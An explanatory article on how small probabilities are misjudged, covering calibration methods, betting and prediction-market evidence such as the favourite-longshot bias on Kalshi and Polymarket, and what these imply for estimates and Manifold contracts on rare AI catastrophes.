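# How very small probabilities are misjudged, and what that does to estimates of rare AI catastrophe

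## What it means for a small probability to be wrong

Arguments about rare catastrophes, including those that AI might cause, often depend on a single small number, the probability that the catastrophe happens. Suppose one person puts the probability of an event that would kill ten million people at 1%, and another puts it at 0.01%. Their estimates differ by less than one percentage point, but the expected loss, which is the probability times the number of deaths, is 100,000 deaths at 1% and 1,000 at 0.01%. A precaution that is worth its price at 1% may be a waste of money at 0.01%.

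Overestimating and underestimating a risk can both do harm. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas that British doctors could use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. In a check on two million patients, the formulas were about equally good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but one of them, NICE Framingham, gave risks that were too high. If doctors had treated patients with an estimated risk of 20% or more, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the better calibrated formula, QRISK2-2011. If the estimates had been too low instead, men who needed treatment would have gone without it.

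### Beliefs and frequencies

What makes a probability wrong is less obvious when it concerns one future event. Such a probability is a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the classic betting analysis, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey. On this analysis, a person's probability for an event is p if p is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone at 1% would pay one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and someone at 0.01% would pay a hundredth of a cent. The analysis is harder to apply to catastrophes, because the winner may be unable to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual repair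 is to take the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they ever place the bet.

A single outcome cannot refute a belief held at 1%, or at 70%. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) notes that someone who gives 0.7 to a proposition that turns out false has not necessarily made a mistake, but someone who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 are true, clearly has. The second person is poorly calibrated. A person is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 5% of the events they give 5% happen. Calibration is therefore a property of a series of judgments. Calling a single estimate of 1% "miscalibrated" is shorthand for saying that the person or method behind it gives 1% to events that don't happen about 1% of the time.

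Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. To draw one, a researcher collects many forecasts with known outcomes, sorts them into bins by stated probability, and plots the share of events in each bin that happened against the average stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal at the left-hand end mean that the forecaster gave unlikely events too high a probability.

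The choice of bins can change how the diagram looks. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows this by plotting one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins. The problem is worse for very small probabilities, because a diagram with ten equal bins has a single point for everything from 0% to 10%, which groups estimates of 1% with estimates of 0.01%.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers with the overall frequency of the event has excellent calibration but conveys no information. If one in a hundred proposed disasters happens, a person who says "1%" to each is calibrated but doesn't know which one to prepare for.

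### Ratios, log-odds and the recalibration equation

Percentage points are a poor unit in the tails (here, probabilities below about 10% or above about 90%). A step from 50% to 50.99% hardly matters, but a step from 0.01% to 1%, which is the same size in points, multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. Comparing probabilities by their ratio works near zero but not near certainty. A system that is 99.99% safe fails a hundredth as often as one that is 99% safe, yet the ratio of those two probabilities is only about 1.01.

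Log-odds are useful for probabilities near 0 and near 1. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has −4.60, 0.1% has −6.91, 0.01% has −9.21, and 99% has +4.60. On this scale, 1% is about as far from 0.01% as it is from 50%. When two probabilities are both small, 1−p is close to 1 for each, so the difference in their log-odds is almost exactly the logarithm of their ratio. Some writers prefer base-10 logarithms, because the log-odds of a probability close to 1 are then roughly the number of nines in it. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), for example, puts 0.9999 at about 4.

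The same scale gives a compact description of how a forecaster goes wrong:

logit(true frequency) = a + b · logit(stated probability)

Here the true frequency is the share of events that happen among those given the stated probability. Statisticians estimate a and b from past forecasts and their outcomes, a method that *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces to Cox in 1958. The intercept, a, multiplies the odds of every event by the same factor, so a value of −0.7 cuts them roughly in half. A forecaster who needs that correction has overstated the probabilities of both likely and unlikely events.

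The slope, b, changes how far the forecasts spread out from 50%. Suppose that a is zero. If b is above 1, the stated probabilities are too near 50%, so the forecaster overstates unlikely events and understates likely ones. If b is below 1, they are too near 0% or 100%, and the forecaster understates unlikely events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, uses "underconfidence" for slopes above 1 and "overconfidence" for slopes below 1. Those words are common in the literature but awkward here, since an "overconfident" forecaster in this sense gives a disaster too low a probability.

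The table applies two invented slopes to the same stated probabilities, with a at zero.

| Stated probability | True frequency if b = 1.5 (too compressed) | True frequency if b = 0.7 (too extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 36% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.16% |

When the true probability is 30%, neither error would change many decisions. At 0.01%, the compressed forecaster overstates the risk a hundredfold and the extreme forecaster understates it about sixteenfold, although their slopes are the same as in the first row.

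The slope alone does not determine whether a forecast is too high or too low, though. If a forecaster has a = −1 and b = 0.7, events given 10% happen about 7% of the time, so those forecasts are too high, while events given 1% happen about 1.5% of the time, so those are too low. Forecasts of around 3.5% are about right. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that, when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, gave risks that were both too high overall and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63.

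Le fits the equation only to contracts priced between 5 and 95 cents, because nearer the ends a one-cent price change produces a large jump in log-odds. That is sensible for Le's purpose, but anyone who uses a slope from that range to correct a probability of 0.1% is assuming that the straight line continues well beyond the data.

Calibration describes a group of forecasts, while a scoring rule grades each forecast separately. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and under both rules a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. If someone gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, the Brier score is 0.04 and the logarithmic score is 0.22. If it doesn't rain, the scores are 0.64 and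 1.61. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting both scores along with calibration, since each measure has faults.

### How many cases a check needs

A researcher needs outcomes to estimate a and b or to draw a reliability diagram, and in the lower tail nearly all outcomes are non-events. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing no events is (1−p)^n. When p is 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no events in 100 cases, so that result does little to distinguish a rate of 1% from a far smaller one.

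Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, turn this expression into a rule for planning small medical trials. They set (1−p)^n equal to the error rate they will accept, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−p)

Rounded up, the number of clean cases needed is 299 to exclude a rate of 1%, 2,995 to exclude 0.1% and 29,956 to exclude 0.01%. This is roughly three divided by p. Larger rates take far fewer cases to rule out. In Carter and Woolson's example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug suffer permanent hearing loss. Seven patients in a row without it are enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that an added treatment has brought the rate below 31%.

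When a forecaster gives small probabilities, understatement is easier to detect than overstatement. Suppose someone gives 0.01% to each of 299 independent events and one of them happens. If those forecasts were right, the chance of at least one event happening was about 3%, so a single event is already good evidence of understatement. If a forecaster says 1% when the truth is 0.01%, about 299 events would all have to fail to happen before anyone could show the overstatement with similar confidence.

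Those figures are only enough to rule out a rate, and a full calibration curve takes much more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. That means around 20,000 cases for an event that occurs 1% of the time, and around 200,000 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. Short tests can mislead even for probabilities in the middle of the scale. In early work, Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated an assessor who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 items, she could look perfectly calibrated as often as half the time.

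Forecasting research has comparatively few questions with extreme probabilities. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that each question gives only one yes-or-no outcome, so it takes many questions to tell even a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. They generated 1,499 questions automatically, and only a small fraction had a forecast below 2% or above 98%. This was partly by design, because they count a "non-extreme base rate" as one mark of a good question.

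One way around the shortage is to forecast events in a simulation that can be rerun. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) pause a computer simulation, ask for probabilities, and then replay it from the same point 1,000 times to see how often each event happens. In their city simulation, 826 of the 3,000 yes-or-no questions concerned events that never happened in any replay. By Carter and Woolson's formula, such an event could still have a chance of up to 0.3%, so 1,000 replays are too few to tell whether its probability is 0.1% or 0.01%.

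The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Neither assumption is safe with AI systems. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) focuses its experiments on one way the second can fail, where a rare, high-risk kind of task is usually absent from the cases used to forecast failures but present once the system is in use. Forecasters could not detect that risk from ordinary tasks, however many the system completed without failing.

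The way forecasting data is collected can also make good forecasts look wrong. If a dataset collected in 2024 includes the question "Will this happen by 2030?" and the question already has an answer, that answer is almost certainly yes, because a no would have to wait until 2030. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures the effect on 2,018 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 of them were due to resolve after the data was collected, but including them raised the observed frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That is an average over the whole probability scale, and the effect may be smaller near zero. Even a third of it, though, would make calibrated 1% forecasts look about half a percentage point too low.

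### The AI events at issue

The rate of some AI failures can be measured over many tasks. For example, a company whose model carries out millions of tasks can count how often the model mistakenly deletes a customer's files. The arithmetic above applies to such failures as long as future tasks resemble the ones counted.

A severe AI failure here means an event in which an AI system causes or enables very large harm, up to human extinction. Less extreme examples are an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's power grid, or an engineered epidemic that kills many thousands of people. Such events could happen more than once, but there is no long record of comparable cases from which to estimate their frequency. Human extinction could happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Surviving a decade would also be weak evidence about whether the annual chance of extinction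 was 1% or 0.01%, because humanity would survive about 90% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

Even forecasts of AI progress, which people will be able to check one day, are hard to evaluate now. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people at most economically valuable work and found that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to test calibration.

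Anyone judging whether a 1% estimate for an AI catastrophe is likely to be too high or too low has to start from other events, such as horse races, elections, laboratory gambles, and wars that experts did or didn't foresee. They then have to argue that the people or methods behind the AI estimate make the same errors. That argument can fail. Le found slopes from 0.69 to 1.83 depending on the subject of the contract and the time left to run, a range that includes both overestimates and underestimates of small probabilities. When Le left one subject out and fitted the pattern to the rest, it predicted the missing subject poorly. A correction learned from elections could therefore be the wrong size for AI catastrophe, or push the estimate in the wrong direction.

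## Prices of unlikely outcomes in betting and prediction markets

Betting markets have produced millions of small probabilities with known outcomes, so they are the easiest place to look for errors in such estimates. The oldest evidence comes from horse racing, where bets on unlikely winners tend to be overpriced. Prediction exchanges have recently added far more data on many more subjects, and the pattern in that data is less regular.

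### The racetrack

In pool betting, the system at American racetracks, the money bet on a race goes into a pool, the track takes a cut, and the people who backed the winner share the rest. The odds on a horse therefore depend on its share of the money. Griffith's *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949) compared those odds with results. It treated the odds as the crowd's "psychological probability" and the percentage of winners at each level of odds as the true probability. Horses at long odds won less often than the betting implied, and favourites won more often. Mukhtar Ali found the same pattern in more than 20,000 races in a 1977 study, described in Qiu and Qiu's *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026). Richard Thaler and William Ziemba brought it to a wider audience of economists in a 1988 column on anomalies, which Whelan's *Pari-Mutuel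 Betting Markets* (2026) recommends to students as a summary of the proposed explanations.

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used a much larger sample, all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. People who bet on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of their money. Betting at random lost 23%, and betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. A winning $1 bet at 100/1 returns $101, so an average loss of 61% means the horse wins about one race in 260. For the loss to be only 23%, as with random bets, the horse would have to win about one race in 130. So compared with a horse picked at random, the longshot cost about twice what its chances justified.

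Snowberg and Wolfers found similar curves in Australia and Britain, although bookmakers set the odds in Britain and compete with a state-run pool in Australia. They also cite about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan that showed no such bias. In their own data, bets on favourites lost less than bets on longshots but still lost money on average, and they found no sign that bets on extreme favourites make money, as Thaler and Ziemba had suggested they might.

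### Kalshi

Prediction exchanges let people trade contracts on elections, inflation, temperatures and other outcomes. Kalshi, the first with a federal licence in the United States, opened in 2021. A trader there might pay 5 cents for a Yes contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, while another trader pays 95 cents for the No contract.

For *Makers and Takers* (2026), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan collected prices for 46,282 Yes contracts on 12,403 events, up to April 2025. They kept contracts that were open for at least 24 hours, had at least $1,000 of trading and ended with the best offers to buy and sell no more than 20 cents apart. For each contract they recorded the last price before trading closed and any available prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Counting the No side of every trade, they had 313,972 prices, about a third of them at 10 cents or less.

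On average, people who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The gap is wide mainly because the same pricing error is a larger share of a low price than of a high one. If a 5-cent Yes contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% before fees, while those who paid 95 cents for No win 97% of the time and gain about 2%. A 60% loss on a 5-cent contract means it pays out about 2% of the time, so its price is about two and a half times too high.

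Fees explain little of this. Kalshi charged fees only to takers, who accept offers posted by other traders, called makers. The fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent. Across all prices, takers lost 31.46% on average after fees, and makers lost 9.64%. Takers did worse partly because they bought most of the cheap contracts, but makers who bought cheap contracts also lost money.

Some of the loss comes from the last day of trading, when makers lost about as much as takers on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues suggest a link to an earlier finding that traders of sports contracts overpaid for losing teams in the final 15 minutes. A risk estimate for the next decade is not much like a bet on a team that is about to lose, so the 60% figure should not be applied to it directly. But cheap contracts also lost money on earlier days.

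Kalshi's pricing rules also made contracts on very unlikely events too expensive. Traders could only use whole cents, from 1 to 99, so a Yes contract on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance cost at least ten times what it was worth.

Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is weakening. For each year, they regressed the profit on a Yes contract on its price. If prices were fair, profit would not depend on price. In 2024, profit rose by 4.8 cents for each extra dollar of price, and in the first four months of 2025 by only 2.1 cents. But the figure was also low in 2022, at 2.3 cents, and it rose in each of the next two years.

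The improvement in 2025 was also confined to expensive Yes contracts. On the fitted lines, the profit on a 95-cent Yes contract fell from about 2.8 cents in 2024 to 0.1 cents in 2025, while the loss on a 5-cent Yes contract rose from 1.6 cents to 1.7. A bet that some unlikely disaster will happen is a cheap Yes contract, so the improvement is only weak evidence that such bets are becoming better priced.

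### Polymarket and the choice of average

Polymarket is a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades made there by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They defined longshots as purchases below 10 cents and favourites as purchases at 90 cents or more, and calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until the outcome was known. Buyers spent $273.6 million on longshots in contracts with known outcomes, at an average price of 1.17 cents.

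Whether these longshots lost money on average depends on how they are weighted. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as a presidential election with a separate contract for each candidate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave equal weight first to each contract, then to each dollar, and then to each event.

| Unit given equal weight | Return on longshots | 95% interval | Return on favourites |
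|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | +0.83% |
| Contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.28% |
| Event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.39% |

The same purchases can show an average gain or an average loss, depending on how the returns are averaged. Suppose event A has one contract, on which longshot buyers gain 40%, and event B has nine contracts, on each of which they lose 20%. The average return is a 14% loss across the ten contracts but a 10% gain across the two events. If buyers spent $50 on A and $950 on B, they lost $170 of their $1,000, or 17%.

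Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe trace the real reversal by changing one set of weights at a time:

1. With every contract weighted equally, longshots lose 6.30%.
2. If every event has the same total weight, divided equally among its contracts, the loss becomes a gain of 4.03%. Events with many contracts had worse returns, and they no longer count many times over.
3. Weighting the contracts within each event by the money spent on them hardly matters. The gain becomes 4.09%.
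4. Weighting the events themselves by the money spent on them turns the gain into a loss of 19.35%, because buyers spent more on longshots in events where longshots did badly.

The right average depends on the purpose. The dollar figure describes the return on all the money spent, and the other two describe a typical contract and a typical event. Events with only one contract may be a more relevant comparison for a single disaster contract. They make up about four-fifths of the events with longshot purchases, and their longshots lost 2.34%. The positive average over events comes mostly from events with two to five contracts, whose longshots gained 47%.

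The results also depend on the price limit used to define a longshot. If longshots are purchases below 5 cents, the loss per contract falls to 0.53%, and if the limit is 20 cents, longshots lose money on all three averages. The date at which the data end also has a large effect, because recent contracts are included only if they resolved quickly. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before the end of the data, the 6.30% loss per contract became a gain of 30.66%, while the loss per dollar grew to 24.44%.

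These percentages look large partly because the prices are so low. At an average price of 1.17 cents, a loss of 19.35% means that the contracts paid out about 0.94% of the time. Given the uncertainty, the true rate could be between about 0.6% and 1.3%. On average, then, Polymarket's longshot prices were wrong by much less than a factor of ten.

Returns varied widely by subject. Longshots on politics lost 46% per dollar and those on finance lost 72%, so the finance longshots were priced three to four times too high. In crypto and politics, longshots lost money and favourites gained, whether returns are measured per contract or per dollar. In sports, longshots gained 2.43% per contract and 18.11% per dollar, but neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero.

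There is little sign that heavy trading removes such errors. On Polymarket, the quarter of longshot purchases with the most previous trading in the same contract lost 28.72%, compared with 4% to 7% in the other quarters. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the bias at every level of trading volume.

### How subject and time change the slope

Le combined 353 million trades from both exchanges and estimated the recalibration slope separately for different subjects and times to resolution. A slope above 1 means that longshots are overpriced. The table lists some of Le's results for Kalshi.

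| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Prices are generally more compressed when the outcome is further away. Le also divided the trades by size and averaged the slopes over every combination of subject and size. That average rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. (It is not the average of the last column, because the slopes in the table give larger trades more weight.)

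The politics slope of 1.73 may not be the best guide to other slow, contested questions, including those about AI, because the slope on Polymarket for politics more than a month ahead is only 1.08. Polymarket's political prices are clearly compressed at most of the shorter horizons, so both exchanges show compression in politics, but they differ on the distant contracts that matter most here.

Even on Kalshi, the high slope for politics depends on large trades. It is 1.19 for purchases of a single contract and 1.74 for purchases of more than 100. Bürgi and colleagues counted each price once regardless of the amount traded and looked back no more than ten days, which may help explain why they found a weaker relation between price and profit in politics than in most other subjects. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise, after accounting for the many trades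 on the same event.

Weather prices in the last 48 hours before the outcome have the opposite error. They are too extreme, with Le's slopes running from 0.69 to 0.97. Qiu and Qiu studied Polymarket contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents paid out about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Low-priced contracts were slightly overpriced 30 to 48 hours ahead, by about one percentage point at most, and slightly underpriced 3 to 9 hours ahead. Qiu and Qiu then fitted a flexible correction to prices from December to May and applied it to July. The scores improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been chance.

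The evidence from sports is mixed. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games on Kalshi. Prices were close to calibrated from about four hours to half an hour before trading closed. In the last ten minutes they were badly compressed towards 50 cents, with calibration slopes from 1.62 in basketball to 4.56 in hockey, where contracts at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. The paper also cites earlier studies of baseball and hockey betting that found a reverse bias, with favourites overpriced.

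Moshrefi also found that parlays, which are bets that several things will all happen, cost more than the product of the separate prices, and that the excess grew with the number of games, even when the separate prices were well calibrated. An unlikely combination of events can therefore be overpriced even when each event is priced accurately.

Bürgi and colleagues cite research that found no favourite-longshot bias in the Iowa Electronic Markets, an older university project that charged no fees and limited stakes to $500. On InTrade, a former commercial exchange, longshots were overpriced well before a market closed but not near its close.

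### What a slope does to a price

Suppose a contract costs 6 cents and the intercept a is zero. The log-odds of 6% are ln(0.06/0.94), or −2.75. Multiplying by the slope and converting back gives the corrected probability.

| Slope | Where a slope of about this size occurs | Corrected log-odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | Kalshi politics, over a month ahead | −4.76 | 0.8% |
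| 1.32 | Kalshi average, over a month ahead | −3.63 | 2.6% |
| 1.08 | Polymarket politics, over a month ahead | −2.97 | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | Kalshi weather, a few hours ahead | −2.20 | 10% |

The same 6-cent price could thus correspond to a probability of 0.8% or 10%. For a political contract more than a month from resolution, the probability implied by that price differs sixfold between exchanges.

Setting the intercept a to zero is reasonable for Kalshi politics as a whole, where Le's average is −0.006. But for particular combinations of horizon and trade size, the intercept can reach about 0.5 in either direction, which would change the 0.8% in the first row to between 0.5% and 1.4%.

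For a price of 1 cent, the formula gives a corrected probability of 0.035% with a slope of 1.73 and 2.5% with a slope of 0.8. Le estimated the slopes without prices below 5 cents, so they don't support either number. Le repeated the analysis with prices from 1 to 99 cents, but only to check how well subject, horizon and trade size account for the differences between slopes.

Polymarket's results suggest caution about using the formula at such low prices. Below 10 cents, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found small errors that changed direction from one price band to the next, whereas a slope above 1 with no intercept would make every price in that range too high. Polymarket's average longshot price of 1.17 cents allows a rough test of the formula. At that price, Kalshi's slope of 1.32 predicts that about 0.3% of the contracts pay out, but about 0.94% did. A slope of 1.06, Le's average for both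 sports and crypto on Polymarket, predicts 0.9%. So the formula doesn't always fail at low prices, but using Kalshi's slope here would have given only a third of the actual probability.

### Contracts on AI catastrophes

People trade contracts on severe AI failures. The clearest examples are on Manifold, a site where users bet with a play currency called mana.

The largest contract is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. It stood at 14% in an undated listing on Manifold, with 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million, presumably in mana. Contracts on smaller disasters had hardly any trading. *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* stood at 18% in a copy of the page from April 2025, with a volume of 262 mana. A month earlier, *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, a contract on an AI accident that kills at least 500 people before 2028,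 stood at 21%, with a volume of 103 mana. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov lists many more Manifold contracts on AI catastrophe and related events and notes that many are illiquid, meaning that it is hard to trade much without moving the price.

These three have the same form as the contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, with a yes-or-no question and a price between 0 and 100. But none of them is a longshot by the 10-cent definition, since their prices are 14% to 21%, so the losses on longshots provide little direct evidence about them. The prices are within the range that Le used. A slope of 1.73 would change the 14% for human extinction to 4%, and a slope of 0.8 would change it to 19%.

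There are good reasons not to make that correction. Le's most distant group of contracts begins one month before resolution, and Bürgi and colleagues looked back only ten days, while the extinction contract has more than 70 years to run. The two smaller contracts also had far less trading than the $1,000 that Bürgi and colleagues required, even counting one mana as a dollar. Nobody could collect on a Yes bet on extinction. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a post by a Manifold user, describes such prices as closer to opinion polls and adds that the long wait deters people who would bet No.

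Real-money markets do take bets on disasters. Aeon's *What is the real cost of betting on weather catastrophes* reports that bets on the Los Angeles wildfires on Polymarket had passed $1.2 million by mid-January 2025. But those traders could expect to learn the outcome soon, and could collect if they were right.

The wording of AI contracts is another difficulty. A temperature contract depends on a published reading, but someone has to judge whether AI caused a disaster. The contract on ten million deaths also requires the AI to have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. Another Manifold contract, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, covers harm within a three-day period before 2027. It would count all deaths in those three days for which self-driving cars were at fault, as well as the collapse of a bridge that an AI designed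 without human review. A trader who expects many ordinary accidents could buy Yes without believing that any single severe failure is likely.

The contract on 500 deaths is more like the contracts that have a track record. It has a deadline at the start of 2028 and a threshold defined by a number of deaths, and the winners will almost certainly be alive to collect. However, it will still produce only one outcome.

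## Models of why small probabilities are overstated or understated

The cause of longshot overpricing affects how much it matters for AI estimates. If people overestimate small chances, an expert estimating the probability of AI catastrophe may do the same. But if traders leave cheap contracts overpriced because they don't want to lock up their money for years, an expert who stakes no money doesn't have that reason to give a high number. Several models can produce the same overpricing, so the useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

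### Random error near zero

Someone who believes an event has a 0.1% chance can err upwards by almost 100 percentage points but downwards by only 0.1, so careless answers raise the average. If 98% of the people in a survey answer 0.1% and the other 2% pick a number at random between 0% and 100%, the random answers average 50%. The overall mean is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the sincere answer. The median is still 0.1%. Even if the sincere answers varied, the median would move only to about the 51st percentile of those answers.

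Honest imprecision has a similar but milder effect. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%. If half of a group gives an estimate ten times too high (1%) and the other half gives one ten times too low (0.01%), the average is 0.5%, about five times the truth.

The psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error can make the same set of judgments look wrong in opposite directions, depending on how a researcher sorts them. For example, suppose a forecaster assesses many risks, half with a true chance of 1% and half with a true chance of 10%, and gives the right figure 80% of the time and the other figure 20% of the time. The forecaster's average answer for the true 1% risks is 2.8%, which is too high. But a fifth of the risks that the forecaster rates at 1% are really 10% risks, so 2.8% of all the risks rated at 1% happen, and those forecasts are too low.

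Nobody can observe the true probability of AI catastrophe, only people's estimates of it. If one person says 0.01%, random error is a reason to move that figure towards whatever is typical for risks of this kind, which probably means upwards. But if the figure is the average of a hundred people's answers, random error is a reason to think it too high. A simple check is whether the median is also too high, in which case careless respondents are not the main cause.

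### Distorted probabilities or a taste for risk

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight when they choose between gambles. One common formula for this makes the weight a straight line in log-odds:

logit(w) = ln δ + γ · logit(p)

Here p is the true probability and w is the probability that a person's choices imply. If γ is below 1, w is too close to 50%. This equation is the inverse of the recalibration equation, with b equal to 1/γ. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, fitted the curve to prices on Intrade and estimated γ at 0.80 and δ at 0.94. On that curve, a contract on an event with a 1% chance costs 2.3 cents, and one on an event with a 0.1% chance costs 0.37 cents.

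People might end up with such weights because they start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little. Page and Clemen describe research by Craig Fox and Clemen on this habit. People would start at 50% on a yes-or-no question about a catastrophe, but at 10% if the question listed the catastrophe as one of ten scenarios.

The rival explanation for overpriced longshots is that bettors know the chances and enjoy the risk. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that ordinary bets on the winner of a race cannot show which explanation is right, because a researcher can fit any set of odds and results perfectly with either a taste for risk or a pattern of misjudged probabilities.

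They therefore looked at bets on combinations, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order. If bettors simply like risk, an exacta at 39/1 should be as bad a bet as a single horse at 39/1. If they instead misjudge each horse's chance separately, the exacta's price should reflect two smaller errors.

If horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, the odds imply that bettors give A a 20% chance of winning and B a 10% chance. If A wins, the other horses share the remaining 80%, so B's chance of coming second is 10/80, or 12.5%. The chance of A first and B second is therefore 20% times 12.5%, which is 2.5%, or odds of 39/1. For B first and A second, the same method gives 2.2%, or 44/1. The average odds in Snowberg and Wolfers's data were also 39/1 and 44/1.

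Across 197,551 exactas, the misjudgment model came closer to the actual price than the love-of-risk model 57.9% of the time. Its lead was larger for trifectas, which require the first three horses in order (71.1%), and smaller for quinellas, which require the first two in either order (54.0%). Snowberg and Wolfers also used the prices of exactas and quinellas together to predict which of the top two horses had won. The misjudgment model's predictions were positively related to the results, but the love-of-risk model's were negatively related to them, which is hard to reconcile with that model.

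This is good evidence about racetracks, but weaker evidence about very small probabilities. The better model was still off by 28% on an average exacta, and neither model did well at long odds. Snowberg and Wolfers also had too few bets beyond 200/1 to estimate the curve there, so their data give no direct evidence about probabilities of 0.1% or 0.01%. The result also depends on bettors judging an exacta one step at a time, because bettors who misjudged it as a whole would produce the same prices as bettors who love risk. Moshrefi found that the rule of multiplying the separate prices fails on Kalshi, where parlays cost more than the product.

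The result is also hard to apply to an expert's estimate. A bettor who acts as if a 1% chance were 2% might believe it is 2%, or might believe it is 1% and still give it extra weight when choosing a bet. Racetrack prices look the same in both cases, but only a distorted belief would affect the number an expert writes down.

### Traders who disagree

A prediction market's price can also be wrong even when the traders' beliefs are right on average. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed a market in which traders hold different beliefs, have limited budgets and care only about expected profit. Each trader bets their whole budget on Yes if they think the probability is above the price, and on No if they think it is below.

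Suppose Yes costs 3 cents and No costs 97 cents. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so 3% of the money must be on Yes and 97% on No. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, 3% of the traders think the event has a chance above 3%, and the rest think it has a lower chance. In general, the price is p when a share p of the traders think the probability is above p.

That leaves a wide range for the average belief. At the low end, 97% of the traders think the event impossible and 3% put it just above 3%, for an average of 0.09%. At the high end, 97% put it just below 3% and 3% are certain that it will happen, for an average of 5.9%. For a price p, Manski's bounds on the average belief are p² and 2p − p², which are very lopsided when p is small. A price of 3 cents could be over thirty times the average belief, but it can't be less than half of it.

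Those extremes require odd distributions of belief, but ordinary disagreement also produces a large gap between the price and the average belief. If traders' beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 10%, the average is 5%, but the price is 9.1 cents, because 9.1% of the traders put the probability above 9.1%.

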